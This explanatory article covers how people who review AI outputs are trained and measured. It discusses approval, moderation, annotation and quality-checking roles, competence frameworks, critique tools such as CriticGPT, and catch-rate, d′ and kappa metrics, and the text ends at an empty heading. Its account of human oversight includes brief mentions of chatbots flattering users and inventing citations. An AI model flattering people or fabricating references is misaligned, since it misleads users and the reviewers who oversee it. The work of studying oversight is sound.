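# Training and accrediting the people who review AI outputs

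## What people who review AI outputs do

A reviewer of AI outputs is a person who reads what an artificial intelligence system has produced and decides what should happen to it. The output may be a chatbot's reply to a member of the public, a draft letter to someone in debt, or computer code. The reviewer can approve, correct or reject it, or escalate it to someone with more knowledge or authority. Most of these systems now run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next.

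Organisations employ reviewers because AI systems make mistakes and because some laws now require a person to oversee certain uses of AI. Researchers disagree about what human oversight should include, but according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), they agree that spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part of it. Reviewers have many titles (supervisor, rater, prompt reviewer, analyst). Their work falls into four jobs, and one person may do more than one.

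### Four reviewing jobs

The most familiar job is approving an output before anyone relies on it. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes an assistant used by Citizens Advice, a charity network that helps people in England and Wales with benefits, debt and housing problems. The client talks only to a human adviser, who types a question into Caddy. The software searches a short list of trusted sources, including GOV.UK, and drafts an answer for a supervisor to check. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser sees it and goes back to the client. If not, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

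At a public session on Caddy, someone asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and whether the money would be better spent on staff training. Stuart Pearson, who was presenting the tool, called the supervisor a crucial safeguard where accuracy matters most, but he also mentioned plans to automate the handling of answers that are consistently correct. *Building better frontline services*, a more recent government page, reports that Caddy is in over 40 local offices and sends answers for human checks "when needed", so that automation may have begun, with some drafts now reaching advisers without a supervisor's approval.

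People who review AI outputs often edit them before approving them. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, ran two pilots in which software drafted more than 500 letters confirming the advice that clients had received. According to the charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, over 45 per cent were ready to send unchanged, and a further 47 per cent needed only small edits that took less than two or three minutes.

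Other reviewers judge what a filter or a user has flagged, usually after the exchange is over. OpenAI automatically scans conversations for signs of rule-breaking, and users can also report chats, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff read a flagged case together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent behind it. They then decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, whether other people should look at the case more closely, or whether to dismiss it. Microsoft employees have a narrower task. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, they look at flagged prompts (what the user typed) and completions (what the model wrote back) and confirm or correct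 the label that the software attached.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had to decide whether its owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. The following February, Canadian police allege, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. A threshold is the amount of suspicion needed to trigger an action, which is separate from how well the reviewer interprets the signs.

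The plaintiffs now suing OpenAI give a different account. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that the reviewing team found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended alerting the police, but that the department in charge of public relations and political relationships overruled the team. If the allegations are true, the reviewers judged the case well but lacked the authority to act on their judgement.

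Annotators, a third group of reviewers, rate or rank outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the replies. They do not see usernames, but the conversations sometimes include personal details. A contractor summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the chatbot's reply and rates them from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. The aim is a chatbot that flatters less, uses fewer emojis and writes with more restraint. Contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, so a false reply could in principle score well. One contractor complained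 that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

An annotator's mistake affects more people than a supervisor's. If a Caddy supervisor approves a bad draft, one client gets bad advice. A bad rating comes too late to affect the conversation being rated, but together with thousands of other ratings it shapes replies to other users. Pay rates suggest that employers disagree about how skilled this work is. Tom's Hardware reported that Project Lily paid over $50 an hour. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report in which people rating the output of Google's AI said their starting wages were $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters".

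Finally, some people check other reviewers' work. The simplest case is an appeal, in which OpenAI looks again at its decision to ban a user. Appeals can reveal mistaken bans, but nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous conversation. A second reviewer has to look for those errors, for instance by rereading a sample of the cases that colleagues dismissed. In its advert for a *Content Integrity Analyst*, who applies the company's rules to difficult cases, OpenAI lists experience of building quality-assurance programmes, "calibration loops" and measurable systems for reviewer performance as desirable. In a calibration exercise, several reviewers judge the same items, compare their verdicts and work out why they differ. Firms that label text for AI developers also employ quality-assurance staff. In a statement quoted by LADbible, Sama counted such workers among the costs of a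 labelling project.

### How the work differs from moderating what users post

Content moderation, which is older than the review of AI outputs, involves deciding whether users' posts may stay on a platform. Some of what moderators know is useful for reviewing AI outputs, especially the habit of applying a written rule to cases it doesn't clearly cover, but other parts of their work carry over less well.

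Reviewers of AI outputs cannot rely on how a text reads to judge whether it is true. Tone, spelling or account history often reveals a careless or malicious post, but a language model writes the same even, confident prose whether it is right or wrong. Moderators have faced this problem since people began pasting AI text into their posts. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators. One, who helps run a forum for simple explanations, said, "We're not going to be the arbiter of correctness." Volunteer moderators can often leave readers to judge what is true, but a supervisor approving benefits advice has to make sure it is correct. Some moderators do judge the quality of answers, though. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a history forum whose moderators have always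 removed answers that fall short of expert standard.

Some errors are omissions. In Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam imagines a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because every statement in it is true, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. To catch this error, a reviewer has to know what the answer should include and notice what is missing, whereas a moderator looks mainly for things that should not be there.

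Forum moderators and people who review AI outputs also differ in what limits their workload. Gilbert points out that a person needs time to write a good answer, while a machine can produce text far faster. On a forum of human writers, the writers' speed puts some limit on how much moderators have to read. A chatbot will answer as many questions as people ask, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Managers then decide how much a reviewer sees by choosing what share of the outputs to check and how many people to hire.

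The AI systems under review also change. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, began as a prototype in July 2023. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that by the time the government tested it in its app in 2025, engineers had moved it to different software and were running it on Anthropic's models. A reviewer who has learnt which mistakes one version tends to make may find that the next version makes different ones. ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025) quotes the journalist Varsha Bansal, who wrote that the people who rate Google's AI do another round of safety checks on responses for each new model. Spammers change their habits too, but a model update can alter every answer overnight while the prose looks much the same.

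Some newer systems, known as agents, plan tasks, use other software and take actions, such as changing a program's files, as well as writing. Whoever oversees an agent has to judge what it did as well as what it wrote. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that users often struggle to find mistakes even in ordinary outputs.

### A queue of 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical case, a public agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and 1,000 of its answers are waiting for review. Of these, 980 are sound and 20 are harmfully wrong. Someone who relied on a wrong answer might not claim money they are entitled to, or might claim money they will later have to repay. The reviewers do not know how many answers are wrong or which ones they are.

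The numbers are made up, but the setting is realistic enough. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, cites research on chatbots for applicants and caseworkers. Macleod and Austin observe in *Seeing the System*, a study of Caddy, that a poor explanation in welfare advice can affect a person's benefits, housing or debts.

A reviewer can approve, correct, reject or escalate an answer. An approved answer goes to the person who asked. If the answer has a problem that the reviewer can fix, such as a missing deadline, the reviewer corrects it and then sends it. A rejected answer is not sent, and the person has to get help some other way. A reviewer who cannot tell whether an answer is right, perhaps because it depends on an unusual immigration status, can escalate it to a specialist.

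This arrangement is an example of a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act on an output, or at least has the chance to intervene, before it takes effect. If the agency instead sent every answer after ten minutes unless somebody stopped it, there would still be a human in the loop, but that person would have much less to do. The phrase describes where the person is in the process, not how well they do the task. Project Lily's contractors are outside the loop in this sense, however carefully they read, because the conversations they review are already over.

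The reference judgement is the answer that counts as correct when a reviewer is scored, and experts usually set it. In the invented queue, we are simply told that 20 answers are wrong, but in practice setting the reference judgement takes work. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) points out that the "ground truth" against which developers test AI systems usually comes from people, who often disagree. If the agency's experts had judged only whether each statement was true, Tallam's answer with the missing deadline would have counted as sound, and the same queue would have contained fewer than 20 wrong answers.

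Two numbers measure a reviewer's performance against the reference judgements. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. Someone who catches 15 of the 20 faulty answers has a catch rate of 75 per cent, and five harmful answers go out. The false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the same person rejects 49 of the 980 sound answers, that rate is 5 per cent, and 49 people go without a sound answer. Neither number is much use alone. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors but make the chatbot pointless. One who approved everything would have no false rejections and be right 980 times out of 1,000, but would let every error through.

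One reason a catch rate may be low is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong savings limit for a benefit. A reviewer who approves the answer because they never learnt the limit lacks knowledge. A reviewer who has the official page open with the right figure on it, but approves the answer because the system is normally reliable, is showing automation bias. The two mistakes probably need different remedies.

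The agency can truthfully tell the public that a human has checked every answer in the queue, whether its reviewers caught 19 of the errors or none. Macleod and Austin argue that review is meaningful only when reviewers can see the sources and their dates, understand the system's limits, have the power to reject or escalate, and leave a record of what they saw and did. Those conditions mostly concern what the organisation gives its reviewers. They leave open what reviewers themselves must bring for the check to mean something, starting with competence, which is the ability to judge this kind of answer correctly under the conditions of the job.

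## What competence in reviewing consists of

Competence in reviewing consists of several abilities, and a reviewer can have most of them and still approve a harmful answer.

### Seven abilities

The most obvious part of competence is subject knowledge. Without it, a reviewer may approve a wrong savings limit because they never learnt the right one. Reviewers also need to know the review rules well, since these set out what counts as a fault and what to do about it. Suppose the agency forbids the chatbot to promise anyone a payment, because only a caseworker can decide a claim. A former welfare adviser who hasn't learnt that rule may approve "You will get £90 a week" because the sum is right.

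Reviewers also need to know how the particular system they review tends to fail. If a chatbot tends to quote last year's rates every April, a reviewer who knows this will check every figure that month, while another might skim the figures and spend the time on grammar. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points that the AI had wrongly awarded, which required some sense of its strengths and weaknesses. These are participants' impressions from four design workshops, not counts of the errors each approach caught.

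Checking sources well means opening the page that an answer cites and confirming that it is current, covers the person's situation and supports the sentence that cites it. A reviewer without this skill sees a link to GOV.UK and accepts it unopened, even when the page describes a different benefit.

Reviewers have calibrated confidence if they are right about nine times in ten when they feel 90 per cent sure. Someone who learnt the housing rules in 2019 and still feels certain of them won't check whether they have changed. Too little confidence also slows the work, because a reviewer who doubts everything looks everything up and the queue grows.

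A reviewer's willingness to overrule the AI depends partly on character. Someone who has the correct savings limit on screen and still approves an output that gives the wrong one lacks that willingness.

Reviewers also have to know when to escalate. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about joint claims and mentions that their partner controls the bank account. The chatbot may answer the question correctly, but a reviewer who simply approves the answer has missed a possible sign of abuse that a specialist should look at.

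Some of these abilities can make up for others. A reviewer who checks sources quickly can get by with remembering fewer rules. But no other ability can replace readiness to overrule the AI, because a reviewer who spots all 20 faulty answers and approves them anyway has a catch rate of zero.

### Where AI literacy and professional expertise fall short

A reviewer can have plenty of AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI systems work and where they tend to go wrong, and still miss an error because they don't know the subject. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, gives the usual dose and advises taking it with food. A reviewer with no medical training knows that chatbots make things up, so they look up the dose, find that it is right and approve the answer. But ibuprofen raises the risk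 of bleeding in people on warfarin, and nothing in the answer would prompt a generalist to ask about that.

A generalist reviewer who can't confirm a medical answer can still competently recognise the question as medical and escalate it. Rejecting every such answer would only lower their threshold for rejection and block sound answers along with faulty ones.

A doctor would probably catch the ibuprofen, but professional expertise has gaps too. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI-written summary of the evidence for a treatment. The recommendation matches what the doctor already believes, so they approve it without noticing that one of the cited trials does not exist. They know medicine, but either they never learnt that language models invent references or they knew and didn't check. How much the lapse matters depends on how the summary is used. A false reference does little harm to a patient who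 follows sound advice, but it could mislead a hospital committee that is basing policy on that trial.

Faas and colleagues distinguish between domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. The doctor is a domain expert and the generalist is close to an oversight expert, and each might well have caught the other's mistake.

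The answer that Spurthi Tallam imagined, with correct eligibility rules and no application deadline, is a harder case because the reviewer who passed it may have been competent. If the rules require only that each statement be true, the reviewer applied them correctly and the rules are at fault. If the rules require an answer that a person can act on, the reviewer failed. They may not have known that the scheme had a deadline, or they may have known but checked the answer line by line. Since every line was true, even careful line-by-line checking could not have revealed the omission.

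A reviewer is more likely to notice an omission if they decide what a complete answer should contain before reading the chatbot's version. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar idea as a remedy for anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to influence later judgement. The person judges a case before seeing the AI's output. This takes time, which a reviewer with hundreds of answers waiting may not have.

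### What the job has to supply

Reviewers with the right abilities can still fail if they lack authority, time or information. If the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are right, OpenAI's reviewers recognised a threat but lacked the authority to act on it. A reviewer with 15 seconds for each answer has too little time. One who sees the chatbot's answer but not the question cannot know that the person asking takes warfarin. As Sterz and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act lists authority and support alongside the "necessary competence".

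Competence means judging correctly under the conditions of the job, so when those conditions are bad, it can be hard to tell whether the reviewer or the conditions caused an error. An employer can find out by improving the conditions. If a reviewer who missed an error catches similar ones when given ten minutes, the source page and permission to reject, the conditions were the problem. A reviewer who still misses them needs training or different work.

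Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, offer a more formal account of what has to be in place. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the outcome. A reviewer whose reject button records a complaint while the answer goes out regardless does not have it.
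- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what is going wrong and what would put it right. It doesn't have to be perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can boredom: Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing self-driving vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.
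- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly does not have them.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of responsibility on which a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, so an employer cannot fairly blame a reviewer for an error that the reviewer had no power to stop. People in that position seem to feel the same way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. Taking away someone's authority may therefore make them feel less competent, even if they are not.

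Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence out of the four conditions because they see it as something that helps a person meet them, by making the person more likely to get the knowledge they need, stay in control of themselves and use their power well. The four conditions describe a person in a situation, while competence stays with the person from one shift to the next. An expert reviewer at a broken console is competent but ineffective, and a novice who isn't competent may still deal effectively with a particular wrong answer if a colleague has just warned them about it.

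According to Sterz and colleagues, training could in principle help with all four conditions. People who have met a system's errors in training may get better at spotting them later. They can also learn to notice when their attention is slipping, use their controls better, and understand what the job requires. Their paper is conceptual, though, and most of these effects are plausible suggestions, not findings.

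Training seems most useful for epistemic access, since most of the seven abilities involve knowing something or knowing how to find it out. It seems least useful for causal power, because a course can teach reviewers to use a reject button but can't add one to the system. Training also can't do much about a conflict of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to pick the best job candidates and also guard against unfairness, when the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look less suitable. They also suggest that people may stop overriding a system if they have to file a report each time and doubt that they could justify themselves. Shortening the report form would probably help more than a course urging them to be braver.

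### Different roles need different abilities

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on the four conditions and assign different abilities to different roles. In real-time oversight, a person judges single outputs and steps in before they do harm. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many outputs, and may lead to retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Two of their worked examples show how much the required abilities differ:

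| Role | AI-scored job interviews | AI-assisted reading of head scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring managers who can assess applicants and use the system's scores | Radiologists who can read the scans, know the tool's limits and recognise its failures under time pressure |
| Systemic | Technicians who can interpret technical benchmarks | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers who can audit results and investigate incidents |
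| Compliance | Compliance officers who can assess whether a problem is one of fairness | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies with legal and audit expertise |

In the benefits queue, a supervisor who approves individual answers is doing real-time oversight. A colleague who discovers that the chatbot has quoted an old rate 40 times since April is doing systemic oversight. Systemic oversight takes some skill with samples and trends and less knowledge of any one claimant's circumstances, so an excellent supervisor could be poor at it.

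Gaube and colleagues also apply the framework to people with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin pumps. The pump adjusts the insulin by itself, often while the person sleeps, and the person, or sometimes a parent or school nurse, watches for trouble. Whoever is watching needs to read a glucose trend, compare it with symptoms such as shaking or sweating, and override the pump or switch it off if the two don't match. For this task, knowing the patient's body matters more than a medical degree. Clinicians and engineers still do the systemic oversight, studying past data and adjusting the settings. Competent review therefore doesn't always require professional expertise, and the doctor's missed citation suggests that such expertise isn't always enough.

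These examples are proposals about what each role needs, written by co-authors who know each field. Gaube and colleagues did not test whether people with the listed abilities catch more errors. They also use "oversight capability" to cover authority and willingness as well as skill. Separating these is more useful for an employer, because a course can teach a reviewer missing skills but can't provide missing authority, which requires a change to the job description.

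### Whether a reviewer must be able to do the task unaided

It is natural to think that nobody should mark work that they couldn't do themselves. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reviewer who approves an answer vouches for it.
2. To vouch for an answer, a reviewer has to know what a correct answer would contain.
3. The only reliable way to know that is to be able to work out the answer oneself.
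4. If the reviewer needs an AI system's help to work it out, the check is not independent of the technology under review.
5. So a reviewer has to be able to do the task unaided.

Premise 1 holds for a supervisor at Citizens Advice, though less clearly for an annotator who only ranks replies. The omitted deadline supports premise 2, but that premise applies more to approving an answer than to rejecting one. A reviewer can reject an answer because of one false figure, but to approve it they must be satisfied that nothing in it is wrong and nothing important is missing.

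Premise 3 is the weakest, because people can often check an answer that they could not have produced. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can confirm that a finished puzzle is right, including people who could never have solved it. AI developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method takes advantage of the fact that judging an output is typically faster and easier than producing an ideal one. The difference in effort is much smaller for benefits advice. No quick test will show that an answer is complete, so a careful reviewer ends up looking up the rules and working out the answer much as an adviser would.

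Some people who oversee AI systems also need to be able to do the task unaided because they may have to take over when the system fails. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this from catching the system's errors. People with insulin pumps may have to go back to managing their insulin manually, and air traffic controllers may have to switch off an AI function and return to manual procedures. Gaube and colleagues also warn that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, partly because people get less practice. After three years of only approving drafts, a benefits adviser might no longer be able to tell what a draft has left out.

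### Critique tools

Premise 4 concerns reviewers who get help from another AI system, rather than from uncontroversial aids such as a calculator or the official guidance. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried this kind of help in 2024, training a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. For one test, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, then compared how often CriticGPT and human reviewers from the same pool of contractors found them. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs.

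The researchers thought the contractors fell behind mainly because they wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They ranked gaps in specialist knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, second and the difficulty of some bugs third. This ranking was their own judgement after reading the reviews. If it is right, the contractors mainly lacked thoroughness, which is closer to what Sterz and colleagues call self-control than to knowledge.

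Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They also raised more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

CriticGPT seemed to help with more than code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve programming. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer again. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers it had already flagged.

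Tools like this leave the reviewer with plenty to judge. Suppose one flags 18 of the 20 faulty answers in the benefits queue, along with 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only about one in six of the 116 flagged answers is faulty, and sorting them takes the same knowledge of benefits as before. The other two faulty answers are among the 884 unflagged ones, which a reviewer who trusts the tool will not check.

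Premise 4 still holds in a weaker form. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT it reviewed started from the same underlying model, so they may have shared blind spots. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases. A reviewer can reduce the problem by using a critic from a different developer, or by running the code, which doesn't depend on any model's assessment. The study's figures are dated because they come from models of the GPT-4 generation. Newer critics presumably catch more errors, but they also have harder outputs to check.

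### Outputs that exceed almost every reviewer

McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to reliably assess AI models' work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed solution to a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, while experts often need months or years to check a major result.

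Checking a proof has never required referees to be able to find it themselves, so premise 3 fails here. They do have to follow every step, however, and very few people may be able to do that for some of these papers. OpenAI had run into this difficulty in February, when it tried a model on ten research-level problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review.

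Software can do part of the checking. Once somebody has translated a proof into the programming language Lean, a computer can verify each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have been translated this way. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whereas CriticGPT's judgments are guesses. But Lean cannot show that a result is new or important, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

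On 7 October, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others. One such error can be enough to reject a paper, but a reviewer vouching for any of the remaining 719 has to be satisfied with every line of it.

Even the state of the outside review is unclear. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as "confirmed" by that group, but adds that mathematicians still need to assess them. International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group's position was that publication was the start of a process and that people still need time to understand the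 work. This fits better with the International Business Times account.

Reviewers also lack information that mathematical skill can't supply, such as how an AI system produced a paper. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied, as Engadget reported, that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

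No single person could review the whole release, but a group could divide the work. Lean would check the steps, a specialist would compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, and somebody who knows the literature would judge whether the result was new. Each reviewer would need to recognise where their competence ended. A reviewer who reaches that point normally escalates, but for the hardest of these papers there may be nobody to escalate to, in which case the reviewer can honestly report only that the proof remains unchecked.

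Benefits answers are much easier to check because official guidance settles most of them and a trained adviser can work them out. The general argument for unaided ability fails, but an agency can still reasonably require anyone who approves its chatbot's answers to be able to answer the questions themselves.

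## How a reviewer's skill is measured

Comparing two reviewers' skill requires both their catch rates and their false rejection rates. Suppose two people separately review the benefits agency's queue of 1,000. Reviewer A catches 80 per cent of the faulty answers and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewer B catches 95 per cent and wrongly rejects 35 per cent. B lets through only one faulty answer, compared with A's four, but wrongly rejects 343 sound answers, compared with A's 98.

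### Separating skill from threshold

B may be better than A at recognising faults, or just more willing to reject answers. Psychologists distinguish the two with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed as a way to study people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each answer arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects every answer that arouses more than a certain threshold. Faulty answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound answers look odd and some faulty ones look fine. A reviewer who lowers their threshold therefore catches more faults but also rejects more sound answers. To catch more faults and reject fewer sound answers, a reviewer has to get better at telling the two groups apart.

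Psychologists call that ability sensitivity and write it as d′ ("d prime"). It is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound answers arouse, in units of the spread within each group. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for reviewers becomes:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and B's is 1.64 + 0.39, or about 2.0. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however many faults they catch.

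The threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Sound answers wrongly rejected, out of 980 | 98 | 343 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 898 | 656 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

If we take these rates at face value, A and B are about equally skilled and differ mainly in their thresholds. Under the model, if A became as ready to reject as B and wrongly rejected 35 per cent of the sound answers, A would catch about 96 per cent of the faulty ones. But counting correct verdicts makes A look far better than B, and would rank someone who approved everything above both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of a similar problem in research on AI-assisted decisions, where two designs can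 lead to equal performance while changing how much evidence people require.

The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate it from the frequency of faults, the reviewer's sensitivity and the value of each outcome. B catches three more faulty answers than A but wrongly rejects 245 more sound ones, so B's verdicts are preferable only if letting a faulty answer through is more than about 82 times as bad as withholding a sound one. That is unlikely for a chatbot that gives library opening hours, but it might be true of one that tells people which painkillers they can take with warfarin. The agency should make this judgement and tell its reviewers, because otherwise each will choose their own threshold.

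The formula for d′ assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound answers. If this assumption is wrong, d′ shifts somewhat with the threshold, so a gap between 2.1 and 2.0 means little. The formula also fails for a reviewer who catches every faulty answer, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total. A score of 20 out of 20 then counts as 20.5 out of 21, or about 98 per cent.

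Scores also depend on what reviewers see before and during the test. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Changing what they saw beforehand, or how the screen presented the information, significantly affected how well they detected errors. An agency that tests reviewers on a simpler screen than the one they use at work may therefore learn little about how well they perform there.

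### Agreement between reviewers

Measuring catch rates and false rejection rates requires reference judgements from experts, whose time is expensive. Having two reviewers judge the same items and counting how often they agree costs less. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that annotation teams often treat agreement as their main sign of quality.

Raw agreement makes reviewers look better than they are when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers each reject 50 of the 1,000 answers (5 per cent) and give the same verdict on 92 per cent. They have only ten rejections in common. If each had picked 50 answers to reject at random, they would still agree on 90.5 per cent on average, because both would approve most of the answers (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

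Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By this measure the two reviewers barely agree.

But reviewers can have a low kappa without lacking skill. If A and B made their mistakes independently of each other, their kappa would be about 0.04, even though their d′ values are nearly equal. Their different thresholds explain part of this, but the rarity of faults explains more. Even two reviewers with A's rates would reach only about 0.1, because most of the answers they rejected would be sound, and they would seldom reject the same sound answers.

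High agreement doesn't prove skill either. If the agency trained all its reviewers from a sheet with last year's savings limit on it, they would agree perfectly while approving the same wrong answers. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree while all misinterpreting a concept in the same way. In measurement theory, agreement is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) but not of validity (whether it is correct).

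Reviewers may also agree because they have all seen the same suggestion. In the Hindustan Times article with the missing-deadline example, Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers saw an AI model's first guess before labelling text. They worked no faster, but they became more confident and their labels moved towards the guess. When researchers scored the same model against those labels, it appeared to perform much better.

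Published studies often don't report how far their evaluators agreed. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 computational linguistics papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Only 46 per cent reported agreement, and about 30 per cent explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Studies typically used three evaluators, and the median sample was 170 items. No paper used a power analysis to calculate how large a sample it needed. An older survey in *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on long summaries reported agreement. Practice may have improved since, but the two surveys cover different kinds of paper. Some researchers may have measured agreement without reporting it.

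Mei and colleagues also measured their own agreement. On yes-or-no questions about five papers, three contributors matched the lead authors' answers 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The two benefits reviewers agreed more often, at 92 per cent, but their kappa was much lower because chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. A sample paragraph in the same paper, meant to show other researchers how to report such figures, gives different numbers, 73 per cent and 0.54.

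### When disagreement is not error

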